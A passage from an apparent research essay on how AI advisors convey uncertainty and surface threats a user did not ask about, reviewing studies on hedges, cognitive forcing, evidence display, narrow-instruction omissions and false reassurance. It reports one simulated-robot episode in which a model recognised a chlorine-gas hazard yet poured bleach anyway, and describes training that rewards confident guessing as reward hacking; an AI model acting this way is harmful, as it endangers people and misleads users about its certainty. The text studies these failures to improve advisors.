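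*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, is less positive about the results of the same experiment. The experiment had 400 participants and also included a task of estimating numbers from images. The review concludes that the three methods generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, and that some participants became more confident after relying on the AI badly. The disclaimer's one success may be partly due to the task, because people can find a mistake in a logic question by rereading it, which the manager can't do with a flood probability.

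### Hedged wording

The best-known experiment on hedges dates from 2023, when chatbots were much less accurate. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of them wrong. For two groups, half the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

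People who saw the AI's answers without hedges got 63.9% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 72.8% with first-person hedges, a statistically significant gain, and to 67.9% with impersonal hedges, which was not significant. People who answered without the AI did best, at 74.2%.

An exploratory analysis gives participants' accuracy on each kind of answer:

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
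|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Both kinds of hedge made people reject some right answers and more of the wrong ones. The impersonal hedge had the larger effect on individual answers. The first-person group's advantage seems to come partly from wariness about the whole system, because its members also did better on wrong answers that carried no hedge. They also said they were less willing to use the system, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 among people who saw no hedges and 3.36 in the impersonal group.

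The hedges were placed at random, so they didn't show which answers were wrong, and the benefit probably came from what people did after reading them. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The manager can't look up next Sunday's river level, so "I'm not sure" alone would make her doubt the answer without giving her a way to check it.

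The result also depends on the AI being wrong half the time. If hedges had the same effects with a more accurate AI, first-person hedges placed at random would lower people's accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time, and impersonal hedges would do so above about 57%. An advisor that is right 90% of the time therefore needs to hedge mainly on the answers that are most likely to be wrong.

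Small changes in wording can also affect reliance more than most writers would expect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's".

A more recent paper, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), found weaker effects. In the study, 5,151 US adults each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer's perceived accuracy was 3.77 out of 5 with signs of high confidence, such as "85%" or a statement that experts agree, compared with 3.62 with signs of low confidence. Participants then learned whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points if it was and fell by 1.42 if it wasn't, and the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference. The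 study measured first impressions from people who had no decision to make, so it is weak evidence of how a manager would act.

Trust in the chatbot fell most when it made confident errors, and Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. For a security advisor, such caution would be a mistake if it meant understating what the evidence supports. A manager who learns that the advisor always sounds less sure than it should will start to discount its doubts, including the real ones.

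The same researchers interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they understood "confidence" in different ways. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was correct. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked, so she wouldn't need to. An advisor can avoid this confusion by writing "The chance of flooding is about 1%" instead of putting "Confidence: 99%" under a statement that the site is safe.

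### Where the uncertainty appears

Some parts of a long answer can be more reliable than others, so developers might expect more detailed uncertainty information to help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, where 192 people answered eight medical questions with an LLM's help. Half of the LLM's answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Each of the others saw red shading on individual words, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or a single score for the whole answer.

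| | No scores | Words | Reasoning steps | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |
| Accuracy | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |

Shading words significantly increased agreement, when a warning should reduce it. Perhaps the unshaded words looked safe by comparison. The shading reflected how predictable each word was to the model, and every word of a false sentence can be predictable. But highlighting reduced over-reliance in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, so its effect seems to depend on the task.

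Scores on reasoning steps did not change agreement but made participants less likely to check. The estimated chance that a participant clicked on a source link fell from 56% to 32%, and the chance of a web search fell from 34% to 25%. Villavicencio and colleagues think the diagram took the place of outside checks. A manager who receives a neat breakdown of the flood estimate might likewise feel that she has already examined it, and so not call the river authority.

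Both the step scores and the whole-answer score made people less confident in their own answers but no more accurate. None of the displays significantly changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones. The scores may be the reason, since the researchers took them from an LLM's own estimates without testing whether they were calibrated. The researchers also used a different method and a different picture for each display, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of placement.

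Coarse symbols can hide the comparison that a user needs. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) reports an experiment in which 104 people chose replies to customers' emails from a list ranked by an AI. Some saw a decimal score for each reply and others saw a traffic light. On two emails, the AI ranked the right reply second. When the top two scores were 0.50 and 0.24, the lights were yellow and red, and 84% of people with lights chose correctly, compared with 96% of those with numbers. When the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, both lights were yellow, and 88% of people with lights chose correctly, compared with only 66% of those with numbers. People could see from two yellow lights that the choice was open, whereas the numbers always made one reply look like the winner. Two emails are weak evidence, but an advisor that finds two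 options nearly equal could easily say so in words.

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had more success with a system that lists the doubtful parts of a long answer in order of priority, with a reason for each doubt and a possible response. Eighteen people used both this system and ordinary confidence cues, and they checked answers more efficiently and found the work less demanding with the list. The group was small, but a list of this kind gives people a possible response to each doubt, which a score doesn't.

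### Uncertainty and the user's own knowledge

A manager may know the site far better than the advisor, and an honestly stated probability could help her decide when to rely on that knowledge. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 pictures. Participants chose a label, saw an AI's ranked suggestions and chose again. About half also saw the AI's probability for each label.

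People who saw probabilities got 57% right, compared with 52% for those who saw only the ranking. The two groups were about equally confident, so confidence matched accuracy more closely in the group that saw probabilities. Among people who saw only the ranking, those who claimed to know more about animals were more confident. Probabilities removed this pattern by making self-described novices more confident and self-described experts less confident.

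The experiment doesn't show that people combined their knowledge with the AI's. Always choosing the AI's first suggestion would have scored 59%, more than either group did. Participants who rated their own knowledge highly weren't consistently more accurate. They also saw the same pictures as the AI, whereas a campsite manager may have watched the river reach the fence. Her knowledge is most useful when it concerns something the advisor has no data on.

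### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think for themselves before or while they use advice. The practice began in fields such as medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one. An AI advisor could ask the manager to decide first, hold back its recommendation for a minute, or give it only on request.

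If the manager decides before she sees the advisor's recommendation, she has a second opinion that the advisor hasn't influenced. Suppose the advisor is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the manager on 70, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 questions, which include 7 of the advisor's 10 errors. The advisor is wrong in 21% of the cases where they disagree but only 5% of the cases where they agree. Disagreements are therefore worth rechecking, but if she kept her own answer in all of them, she would reject 27 right recommendations to avoid 7 wrong ones.

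If the advice appears after a delay or when the user clicks a button, she can still read it without first forming her own view. These methods do require less effort from her.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes from earlier research that cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos ran the main experiment behind this conclusion in 2021. According to Markus and colleagues, participants relied less on bad advice but had to think harder and didn't enjoy the process. People often found the versions that reduced over-reliance most to be frustrating or cumbersome.

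*AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, a task similar to a security officer's.

A three-minute forcing step on 20 recommendations a day would take a one-person office an hour a day. The advisor could reserve the step for decisions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as whether to leave the tents by the river, and skip it for routine ones, such as ordering drinking water.

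### Evidence that the manager can check

Adding explanations to make advice look accountable can increase over-trust. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that explanations raised reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Five other studies with 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog*, found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. For example, a campsite manager can quickly check a flood warning against a map showing last year's waterline across the site, but not against a page about how the flood model works.

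People seldom leave the screen to check. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 10–28% of people in earlier studies clicked on the links supplied. In its own experiment, 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims and could open two pieces of evidence beside each verdict. Here, 64% opened both pieces for every claim. They accepted 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones.

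That ratio is much better than most methods achieved, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap the evidence produced. Participants also lost nothing by choosing to "do more research" instead of accepting a verdict, an option that a county with a Friday deadline may not have.

The researchers also found that people who were given a written explanation were less likely to open all the evidence. In the two groups with an explanation, 55% and 57% opened all of it, compared with 83% of those without one. Some participants trusted evidence more when it contained statistics, even though the researchers had removed the names of all the sources. An advisor should therefore say where a figure came from and put the original beside it.

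A more radical proposal, known as evaluative AI, drops the recommendation and gives evidence for and against each option. For the campsite, it might list saturated ground as a reason to move and a dry forecast as a reason to stay. The manager would have no recommendation to follow blindly, but two lists of equal length could make a 1% risk look like an even chance. She would also have to work out whether a 1% risk justifies moving, and LeClerc's road-salting participants did that kind of calculation badly. It is safer to present the arguments on both sides alongside the probability and the recommendation.

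### Time pressure and repeated use

Participants spent only about 20 minutes in Kim and colleagues' experiment and about 24 minutes in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment. Neither team followed people over weeks of use, and Kim and colleagues caution that people may behave differently once they are familiar with a system.

A hedge used only when the AI is less certain has a fair chance of continuing to influence the manager, at least for common threats, because she can check it against experience. If hedged storm forecasts miss more often than the others, she will learn to take the hedge seriously. She will probably stop reading a disclaimer that appears on every forecast.

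Time pressure undermines hedges more than their short length suggests. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent about 23 seconds longer on answers with an impersonal hedge than on answers without one. If they used that time to check the answer, a hedge may only lower trust in good and bad advice alike when a manager has no time to check. Forcing takes even longer and is likely to be the first thing she skips in an emergency. She could do the thinking in advance, for instance by writing down during the planning week what would make her close a gate.

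People paid attention to evidence on the screen when they had up to five minutes per claim. An evacuation decision might allow only one minute, which is enough time to look at a map or a photograph of the river but not to read two documents.

### Asking for what the manager knows

A typical cautious recommendation about the festival's crowd might read:

> Crowd crush could be a concern near the north gate, although I can't be certain. You may wish to consider widening the gate. AI can make mistakes, so please verify this information.

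The manager can't tell from this how likely a crush is or what she should verify. A better version identifies the one point that she is better placed to judge:

> I recommend widening the north gate, which would cost $0.4m. The chance of a crowd crush during the three-day festival is about 4%, and I have assumed a loss of $20m. I'm mainly unsure how people will leave after the last act. If most of them use the north gate, the chance is 5%. If they split evenly between the two gates, it is 1%, and the work isn't worth its cost. From the site plan, I think most people using the north gate is three times as likely as an even split, but you have watched this crowd leave and I haven't. Which gate did most people use last year? If you don't know, I still recommend widening the north gate.

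The figures are consistent, since three-quarters of 5% plus a quarter of 1% is 4%. If widening the gate prevents a crush completely, it is worthwhile when the chance of a crush is above 2%. There is a one in four chance that the manager's answer will lower the estimate to 1%, in which case the county can skip the work and accept an expected loss of $0.2m instead of spending $0.4m. Her answer takes a few seconds and saves the county $50,000 on average.

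The advisor asks the manager what she saw rather than whether 4% sounds right to her. People who think they know a subject tend to be confident in their judgements whether or not those judgements are accurate, but most managers can remember which gate was crowded.

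## Pointing out threats that were ranked low or left out

The question about the north gate helps only with a danger the advisor has already raised. An advisor could ask it and use the answer to make a good plan for the gate, but never mention that the tents stand on low ground beside a river. That advice would give the manager no reason to consider flooding.

Advice can give false reassurance, an impression of safety while a danger is present, without containing a false statement. If the manager asks for the three most probable threats to the festival, the advisor can accurately answer heat illness, a severe storm and a crowd crush. Those three make up $1.65m of the $2.55m expected loss. The manager doesn't hear about the flood or the vehicle attack, which make up the other $0.9m, or 35%.

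### Four ways to lose sight of a threat

| Situation | Festival example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed and ranked low | The attack comes last in a list of five, with only "0.2%" beside it | Giving the loss as well as the probability |
| Cut from a short list | The flood is fourth by probability and the list stops at three | Naming serious threats below the cut-off |
| Noticed but outside the question | The manager asks where to put drinking-water taps, and the site map shows tents on low ground | A second check with an open question |
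| Invisible for lack of data | The advisor receives no flood warnings or police reports | Getting the data, or admitting the gap |

Ranking by expected loss would improve the short list. The top three would then be the crush, the flood and the storm, which make up 82% of the total. But this list leaves out heat illness, which has an even chance of happening. Any cut-off leaves out some threats, so the manager needs to know which ones.

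### What readers assume about a short list

Experiments with fault trees, diagrams that break a failure down into its possible causes, suggest that a manager given a short list would allow too little for what it leaves out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes one in which students estimated how many of every 100 failures to start a car came from each cause. One group saw six named causes and a line for "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the six, plus the same extra line.

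Students with the full diagram put 7.8% of failures under "other". In one shortened version, that figure should have risen to 46.8% to cover the three missing causes, but it only doubled. Students who saw that version therefore accounted for about a fifth of the missing failures, even though the instructions warned that the named causes probably didn't cover everything. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start.

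A short list might likewise make the whole festival look safer, and ending it with "other threats are possible" would probably do little to correct this. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested several explanations for the effect and identified biased availability, in which people judge from the causes that come to mind, as a broad threat to such estimates. If that is right, the advisor has to name the flood for the manager to consider it.

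The same effect weakens an argument for imperfect advisors. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) points out that when an AI system serves as a second check, a hazard slips through only if the person and the system both miss it. If a person spots 80% of hazards, the system spots 70%, and their errors are unrelated, 6% get past both, compared with 20% for the person alone.

This works only if the manager keeps looking for herself. Suppose a tidy list makes her stop early, so she spots only 40% of the hazards the advisor leaves out. Together they then miss 18% of all hazards, and most of the benefit is lost. If she spots fewer than a third of the hazards the advisor leaves out, she would do better without the advisor. Writing her own list of hazards before she reads the advisor's would protect her against this.

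### When the question is too narrow

Managers often ask about one job at a time. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether such requests stop LLMs from reporting other dangers. The title refers to inattentional blindness, people's failure to notice something in plain view while they concentrate on a task. In an experiment the paper cites, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report an image of a gorilla that researchers had inserted into it.

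Shin combined eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight life-threatening findings, such as air trapped around a lung, to make 64 short radiology scenarios. Shin gave each scenario to four LLMs with three instructions. The open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings, the focused one asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the strict one told the model to report only the nodule. The table shows how often each model reported the life-threatening finding.

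| Model | Open | Focused | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

The inattentional gap is the drop from the open column to either of the other columns. The models reported the finding when the request was open, so the narrower request must have caused the omission. They still completed the nodule work-up in 91% of cases when Shin repeated the focused requests, so a test that graded only the work-up would have missed the problem.

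The lowest figures may slightly exaggerate how often the models left out the finding, because Shin's AI judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. When the judges read the repeated answers in full, they saw the finding mentioned in about 20% of those from the two OpenAI models. But readers can easily overlook a warning that far down an answer.

The length of the answer also seems to matter. In a test with 24 of the scenarios, adding one narrow question to the request cut the rate at which the models reported the danger from 100% to nearly zero, and shortened the average answer from 1,770 characters to 189. With three questions, the answers were longer and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported the danger 88% of the time, but the OpenAI models still never did. A county that tells its advisor to answer in one line could therefore miss these warnings.

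Three larger models differed sharply. GPT-5 never reported the danger under either narrow instruction, though some of its answers were empty, which left 21 of the 24 scenarios for comparison under the strict instruction and only 9 under the focused one. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the danger in at most 9% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 83% to 96%. Opus 4.8 reported it in 96% of cases even when the instruction forbade mentioning other findings and counted any mention as a failure. The companies have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages don't reliably describe current products, but they show that a model can answer a narrow question and still report a danger.

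Under the strict instruction, a model that reports only the nodule is doing literally what the user asked. But a manager who asks about drinking-water taps may not have thought of a flood, and she hasn't decided that she doesn't want to hear about one.

### A second, open-ended check

Shin also tested whether a second model could catch such omissions. GPT-4o mini wrote 24 focused reports, none of which mentioned the life-threatening finding. Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each report with the original text and told it to flag any critical finding the report had omitted. It flagged the missing finding in all 24 reports. On 24 similar texts with no hidden danger, it raised three false alerts, none of which invented an acute finding.

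This result is promising, but the test was small. A checker that misses one danger in ten would still catch all 24 about 8% of the time. False alerts would also outnumber real ones in ordinary use, because few requests involve a hidden serious danger. If 10 requests in 1,000 did, a checker with Shin's rates would flag all 10 and raise about 124 false alerts. An office could tolerate that if each took a minute to dismiss.

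For the festival, the second model would receive the site map, the river records, the draft plan for the taps and the question "What here could seriously harm people, whatever the plan is about?" It is uncertain how well this would work, because Shin's texts stated the dangerous finding outright, while the county's files may not mention that the campsite could flood. The model would then have to infer the risk from the map and the records.

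Shin also tested the models on 36 driving scenarios, where they had to report on the vehicle ahead while another hazard was present, such as a child entering the road. With the focused instruction, they still mentioned the hazard 58% to 97% of the time. The gap was smaller than in radiology, which Shin attributes to how obvious the driving hazards were. By that reasoning, a model would be more likely to omit a contour line on a site map than a report of an armed man.

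Shin's image experiment is closer to the work of a security camera. Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to chest images and asked the models to count ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, although it did 96% of the time when asked to describe everything in the image. A system that counts people at a gate might similarly fail to report an abandoned bag, but Shin did not test security images or documents.

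A warning must also come before the decision. *SayDo* (2026) tests newer models on tasks that range from chat to controlling a simulated robot. Models never mentioned the hazard in 32% of the robot episodes that ended in an unsafe action, compared with 3% in single-turn chat. Part of that difference arose because the grader saw less of the models' output in the robot episodes. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, but it decided to mention this in its final report and poured the bleach anyway. An advisor that puts the flood risk in the last paragraph of a long plan makes a milder version of this mistake, because the manager may have started work before she reads it.

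### When the advisor has no data

Rechecking the files will not reveal a flood warning that was never in them. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) opens with such a case in Tucson, Arizona. During a flash flood warning, an assistant without access to official alerts said there were none, when the National Weather Service had issued two.

To measure how often this happens, Fadurudeen recorded real alerts over four days in October 2026 and replayed 117 cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6. An alert was in force in 69 cases. Another 32 were US locations without an alert, and the rest were outside the US. An answer counted as false reassurance if it denied that there was an alert or a hazard.

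| What the model received | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm without an alert | Moderate or greater alarm without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts, neutral prompt | 37.7% | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| No alerts, told to disclose this | 44.9% | 100% | 46.9% |
| Alerts, neutral prompt | 0% | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| Alerts, full production prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Telling the model to disclose its blind spot did not help. It disclosed the gap in 12 of 69 answers, but 31 others (44.9%) gave false reassurance by describing calm conditions or no immediate threat. The rate without the instruction was 37.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the instruction may have had no effect on it. None of the false reassurances in the replay explicitly denied an alert, which makes them hard to detect automatically. A keyword search caught only 4 of 57.

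Giving the model the alerts removed false reassurance, but the model still raised too many alarms. With a neutral prompt, it raised an alarm in 28 of the 32 cases without an alert. All but one of these alarms were only "minor", but a manager who sees "minor" every quiet morning will learn to ignore it, just as she would ignore a disclaimer on every answer.

Adding a one-sentence instruction to say plainly when there were no active alerts and not to invent urgency reduced the alarm rate from 87.5% to 31.3%. Removing the same sentence from the production prompt changed almost nothing, so something else in that prompt must have had a similar effect.

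Fadurudeen built the system and was the only person who labelled the answers. The production version's false reassurance rate was 9.1% in a first round of labelling and fell to zero under categories written after that round. Even 9.1% would be far below the rates without alerts, so this weakness doesn't change the result of the main comparison. The cases came from 59 separate events, almost none of them tornadoes or tropical storms, and all the answers came from one model.

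An advisor with a data feed can also pass on false alarms from it. An early version of Fadurudeen's dataset contained ten tsunami warnings that were really nationwide tests, because the system had not checked the field that marks a message as a test.

### "No warning found" and "warnings not checked"

Fadurudeen recommends that an assistant distinguish between finding no alert and not having checked. For the festival, this distinction can decide whether the tents move. Suppose the flood risk is 1% before anyone looks for a flood watch, the weather service's notice that flooding is possible. Suppose also that the service issues a watch by Thursday before 80% of such floods and before 2% of dry weekends. If the advisor checks on Thursday and finds no watch, the risk becomes:

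(1% × 20%) / (1% × 20% + 99% × 98%) = 0.2%

If there are no flood watches, the risk is 0.2%. That is below the 0.5% at which moving the campsite is worthwhile, so the tents can stay. If nobody has checked for flood watches, the risk is still 1% and the tents should move. An advisor that writes "there are no flood watches" without having looked is presenting a 1% risk as a 0.2% risk, and the manager will wrongly leave the tents where they are.

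The model's input may not show that a source was never checked. In Fadurudeen's replay without alerts, the input contained neither the alerts nor an error message. The software around the model should record which sources it tried, when it tried them and whether they responded, and pass that record to the model. The county can list the required sources in advance, such as flood watches, police threat reports and road closures, so that any source that fails to respond shows up as a gap.

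### False assurances from other tools

Having data doesn't help if a source wrongly reports that all is well. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied this problem in LLMs that audit code for security flaws. Each model read code along with notes from an analysis tool. The researchers falsified some notes to report a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing check as missing (a false alarm).

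Across eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits, false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, but false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually spot a false assurance but seldom checked for one unasked. Being told that something is missing prompts the model to search for it, which it has less reason to do when told that it is there.

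Security paperwork contains many such assurances, such as statements that the contractor has cleared the drains, the barriers are in place, or the site is outside the flood zone. If advisors treat these assurances as the code auditors treated theirs, one outdated inspection report could lead them to leave flooding out of the assessment before they rank any threats. This extrapolates from a study that covered only code, and a few of the models in it did not show the pattern clearly.

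Instructions were not a reliable fix. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the first set of code, but only from 38% to 45% on new code, which was not significant. A separate verification step did better. In a preplanned test, showing deepseek-chat which claims the code contradicted raised its accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained six points, which could have been chance.

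An AI advisor can't inspect a drain the way a code auditor can settle a claim by reading the code. The advisor can at least separate what it has confirmed from what someone has told it. For example, it could write, "The contractor reported on 3 May that the drains were clear. I have seen no inspection since." The manager can then ask for a photograph.

### How people judge a miss

People may blame an advisor that answered only the question about taps if a flood follows. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments with 33 participants each. Participants saw sequences of images from railway lines, in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected, and rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100.

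In the second experiment, scores averaged 95 for perfect detection, 79 for false alarms and 65 for misses. A miss scored 38 if the person was on the tracks just ahead of the train, and 80 if the person was far away and clear of the tracks. Participants gave dangerous misses lower scores even though Müller had told them that the AI's only job was to detect people and that it could not judge danger.

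The manager would probably do the same. If people drown at the campsite, the advisor will not restore her trust by pointing out that she asked only about the taps. However, the study measured laypeople's ratings rather than their decisions, and experienced officials might be more forgiving of a system's limits.

Müller's participants could also see every miss, because the original image was shown beside the highlighted one. A manager can't see that an advisor has left out the flood, so developers shouldn't rely on complaints to learn what it omits.

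### What a long list costs

Listing every conceivable threat would prevent omissions but make the list less useful. False alarms made participants less likely to comply in LeClerc's road-salting experiments, and *AWARE* (2025), a paper on emergency warning systems, reviews similar concerns about over-alerting. Extra items can also make a correct warning less effective.

*The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments with 3,059 Americans. People judged a drug less risky when its description listed trivial side effects alongside the serious ones than when it listed only the serious ones. Adding sunburn and blisters to the festival list might therefore make the flood look less alarming, even though each extra item is a real risk.

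Adding serious threats may not have this effect. In *The paradox of argument strength*, people were less supportive of renovating a swimming pool when four weak arguments accompanied a strong one, but more supportive when the added arguments were moderately strong. The flood has a large expected loss, so it should strengthen a list that already includes the crush. It is harder to predict how readers would treat the attack, which is severe but very unlikely.

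The US Food and Drug Administration has faced the same choice. Pink Sheet's *Rx Drug Ads* reports that the agency considered limiting the risks in television drug advertisements to those that are severe, serious or actionable, and that its own study found such a limit improved people's recall of the risks. "Actionable" is a useful test for an advisor too, because a manager gains nothing from reading about a danger she can neither reduce nor prepare for.

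Mentioning a remote threat can also make it seem more likely than it is. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing a hazard makes it easier to imagine, whatever the evidence shows. They describe genetic researchers who publicly raised hypothetical risks of their work and soon regretted it as the debate grew heated. If the advisor mentions a vehicle attack without the 0.2% estimate, the county may spend the campsite's money on barriers.

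Moving minor threats to an appendix shortens the list, but the advisor should assume that few people will read the appendix. In a study by Wintle and colleagues, fewer than half of the participants opened a scale that was one click away. The advisor should therefore keep anything that could change a decision in the main text.

### A proposed rule for what to mention

What follows is an argument from the evidence and the cost-loss arithmetic, not an experimental finding. An advisor has a reason to mention a threat outside its main list when:

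- the loss would be large;
- its analytic confidence is low;
- a cheap check could settle the matter; or
- it lacks data that it would normally use.

These reasons alone would justify mentioning far too many threats. A meteorite strike would qualify because the loss would be large, and a generator's padlock would qualify because it is easy to check. Mentioning a threat must also be able to change a decision, and the expected saving must outweigh the burden of adding another line to the list.

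We can roughly estimate that cost. Suppose each extra line makes the manager one percentage point less likely to act on the warnings about the flood and the crush. Acting on them saves the county an average of $0.35m and $0.4m respectively, so each extra line costs 1% of $0.75m, or $7,500. The next table applies this estimate to five threats, again with invented figures. We assume that the manager would not have thought of each threat herself and will act on the advice.

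| Threat | Reason to mention it | Possible response | Average saving | Mention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood (1%, $70m) | All four | Move the tents for $0.35m | $350,000 | Yes |
| Vehicle attack (0.2%, $100m) | Large loss, low confidence, no police reports | Block the road with trucks for $20,000, halving the loss | $80,000 | Yes |
| Contaminated drinking water (0.3%, $10m) | Cheap check | Test it for $500 and replace it if necessary | $29,500 | Yes |
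| Stolen generator (1%, $20,000) | Cheap check | Check the padlock | Under $200 | No |
| Meteorite | Large loss | None | $0 | No |

The flood and the attack are clearly worth mentioning. Even if the manager had a 50% chance of thinking of the flood unprompted, mentioning it would still be worth $175,000. The case for mentioning the drinking water is weaker. If each extra line made her five percentage points less likely to act on the main warnings, the line about the water would cost $37,500, more than it is worth, and the advisor would leave it out. The county could instead put the water test on the caterer's checklist, where it would not distract her from the flood.

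The rule also covers threats that don't yet justify any precaution. Suppose the flood estimate were 0.3%, below the 0.5% threshold, but a river reading had a one in ten chance of raising it to 2.1% and would otherwise lower it to 0.1%. Without the reading, the county would leave the tents and face an expected loss of $210,000. With it, the county would move them only after a high reading, and its expected cost, including flood losses, would be $98,000. An advisor that listed only threats above the action threshold would omit the flood, and the county would miss an expected saving of $112,000 minus the cost of the reading.

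The rule's main weakness is that it relies on the advisor's own estimates. An advisor that wrongly and confidently puts the chance of the flood at 0.01% will leave it out. The open-ended check or the manager's own list might catch such an error. If missing data leave the advisor without an estimate, it can't calculate a saving. It should then name the missing source once, with the decision that might depend on it, instead of listing every danger the source might have revealed.

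The rule should apply even when the manager has asked about something else. If she writes "only the taps, please", a sentence about a danger to life takes her a few seconds to read. The advisor can leave less serious matters until she asks.

If she asks for the three most likely threats and the advisor has no access to flood watches or police reports, it might write:

> The chance of flooding at the campsite is about 1%, but the expected loss is larger than for heat or storms. I can't see flood watches, so could you check the weather service's website for one on Thursday? If there is no watch, the chance falls to 0.2% and the tents can stay. If there is one, or you can't check, I recommend moving them. You asked for the three most likely threats, which are heat illness (50%), a severe storm (30%) and a crowd crush (4%). I haven't seen any police reports either, so my 0.2% estimate for a vehicle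 attack is the general rate at outdoor festivals. Could you ask the police whether they know of a threat to this one?

The flood comes first because only it has a deadline. Looking up the watch takes about a minute and, based on the figures above, saves the county about $0.2m on average compared with moving the tents straight away.

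## Training a model to behave this way

An LLM won't reliably write a message like that one without suitable training. Developers build an LLM in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. In post-training, it answers practice questions, a person or a program scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Using scores as rewards in this way is called reinforcement learning. If confident answers earn higher scores, the model learns to sound confident whether or not it has good evidence.

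### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

Most tests of LLMs give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a one in ten chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and none if it answers "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers choose between models, and between training methods, partly by these scores.

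This kind of grading would be especially harmful for a security advisor. If the question is whether the campsite will flood, "no" is right 99 times in 100, and a grader that accepts only yes or no can't reward the answer "1%". A model trained this way would learn to tell the manager that the site is safe.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on their preferences learns to hide its uncertainty. The paper calls this a form of reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its score without doing the job better.

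Pretraining harms calibration less than reinforcement learning does. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But a pretrained model will still make up answers about facts that rarely appear in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts about one county's drains are probably at least as rare in the text.

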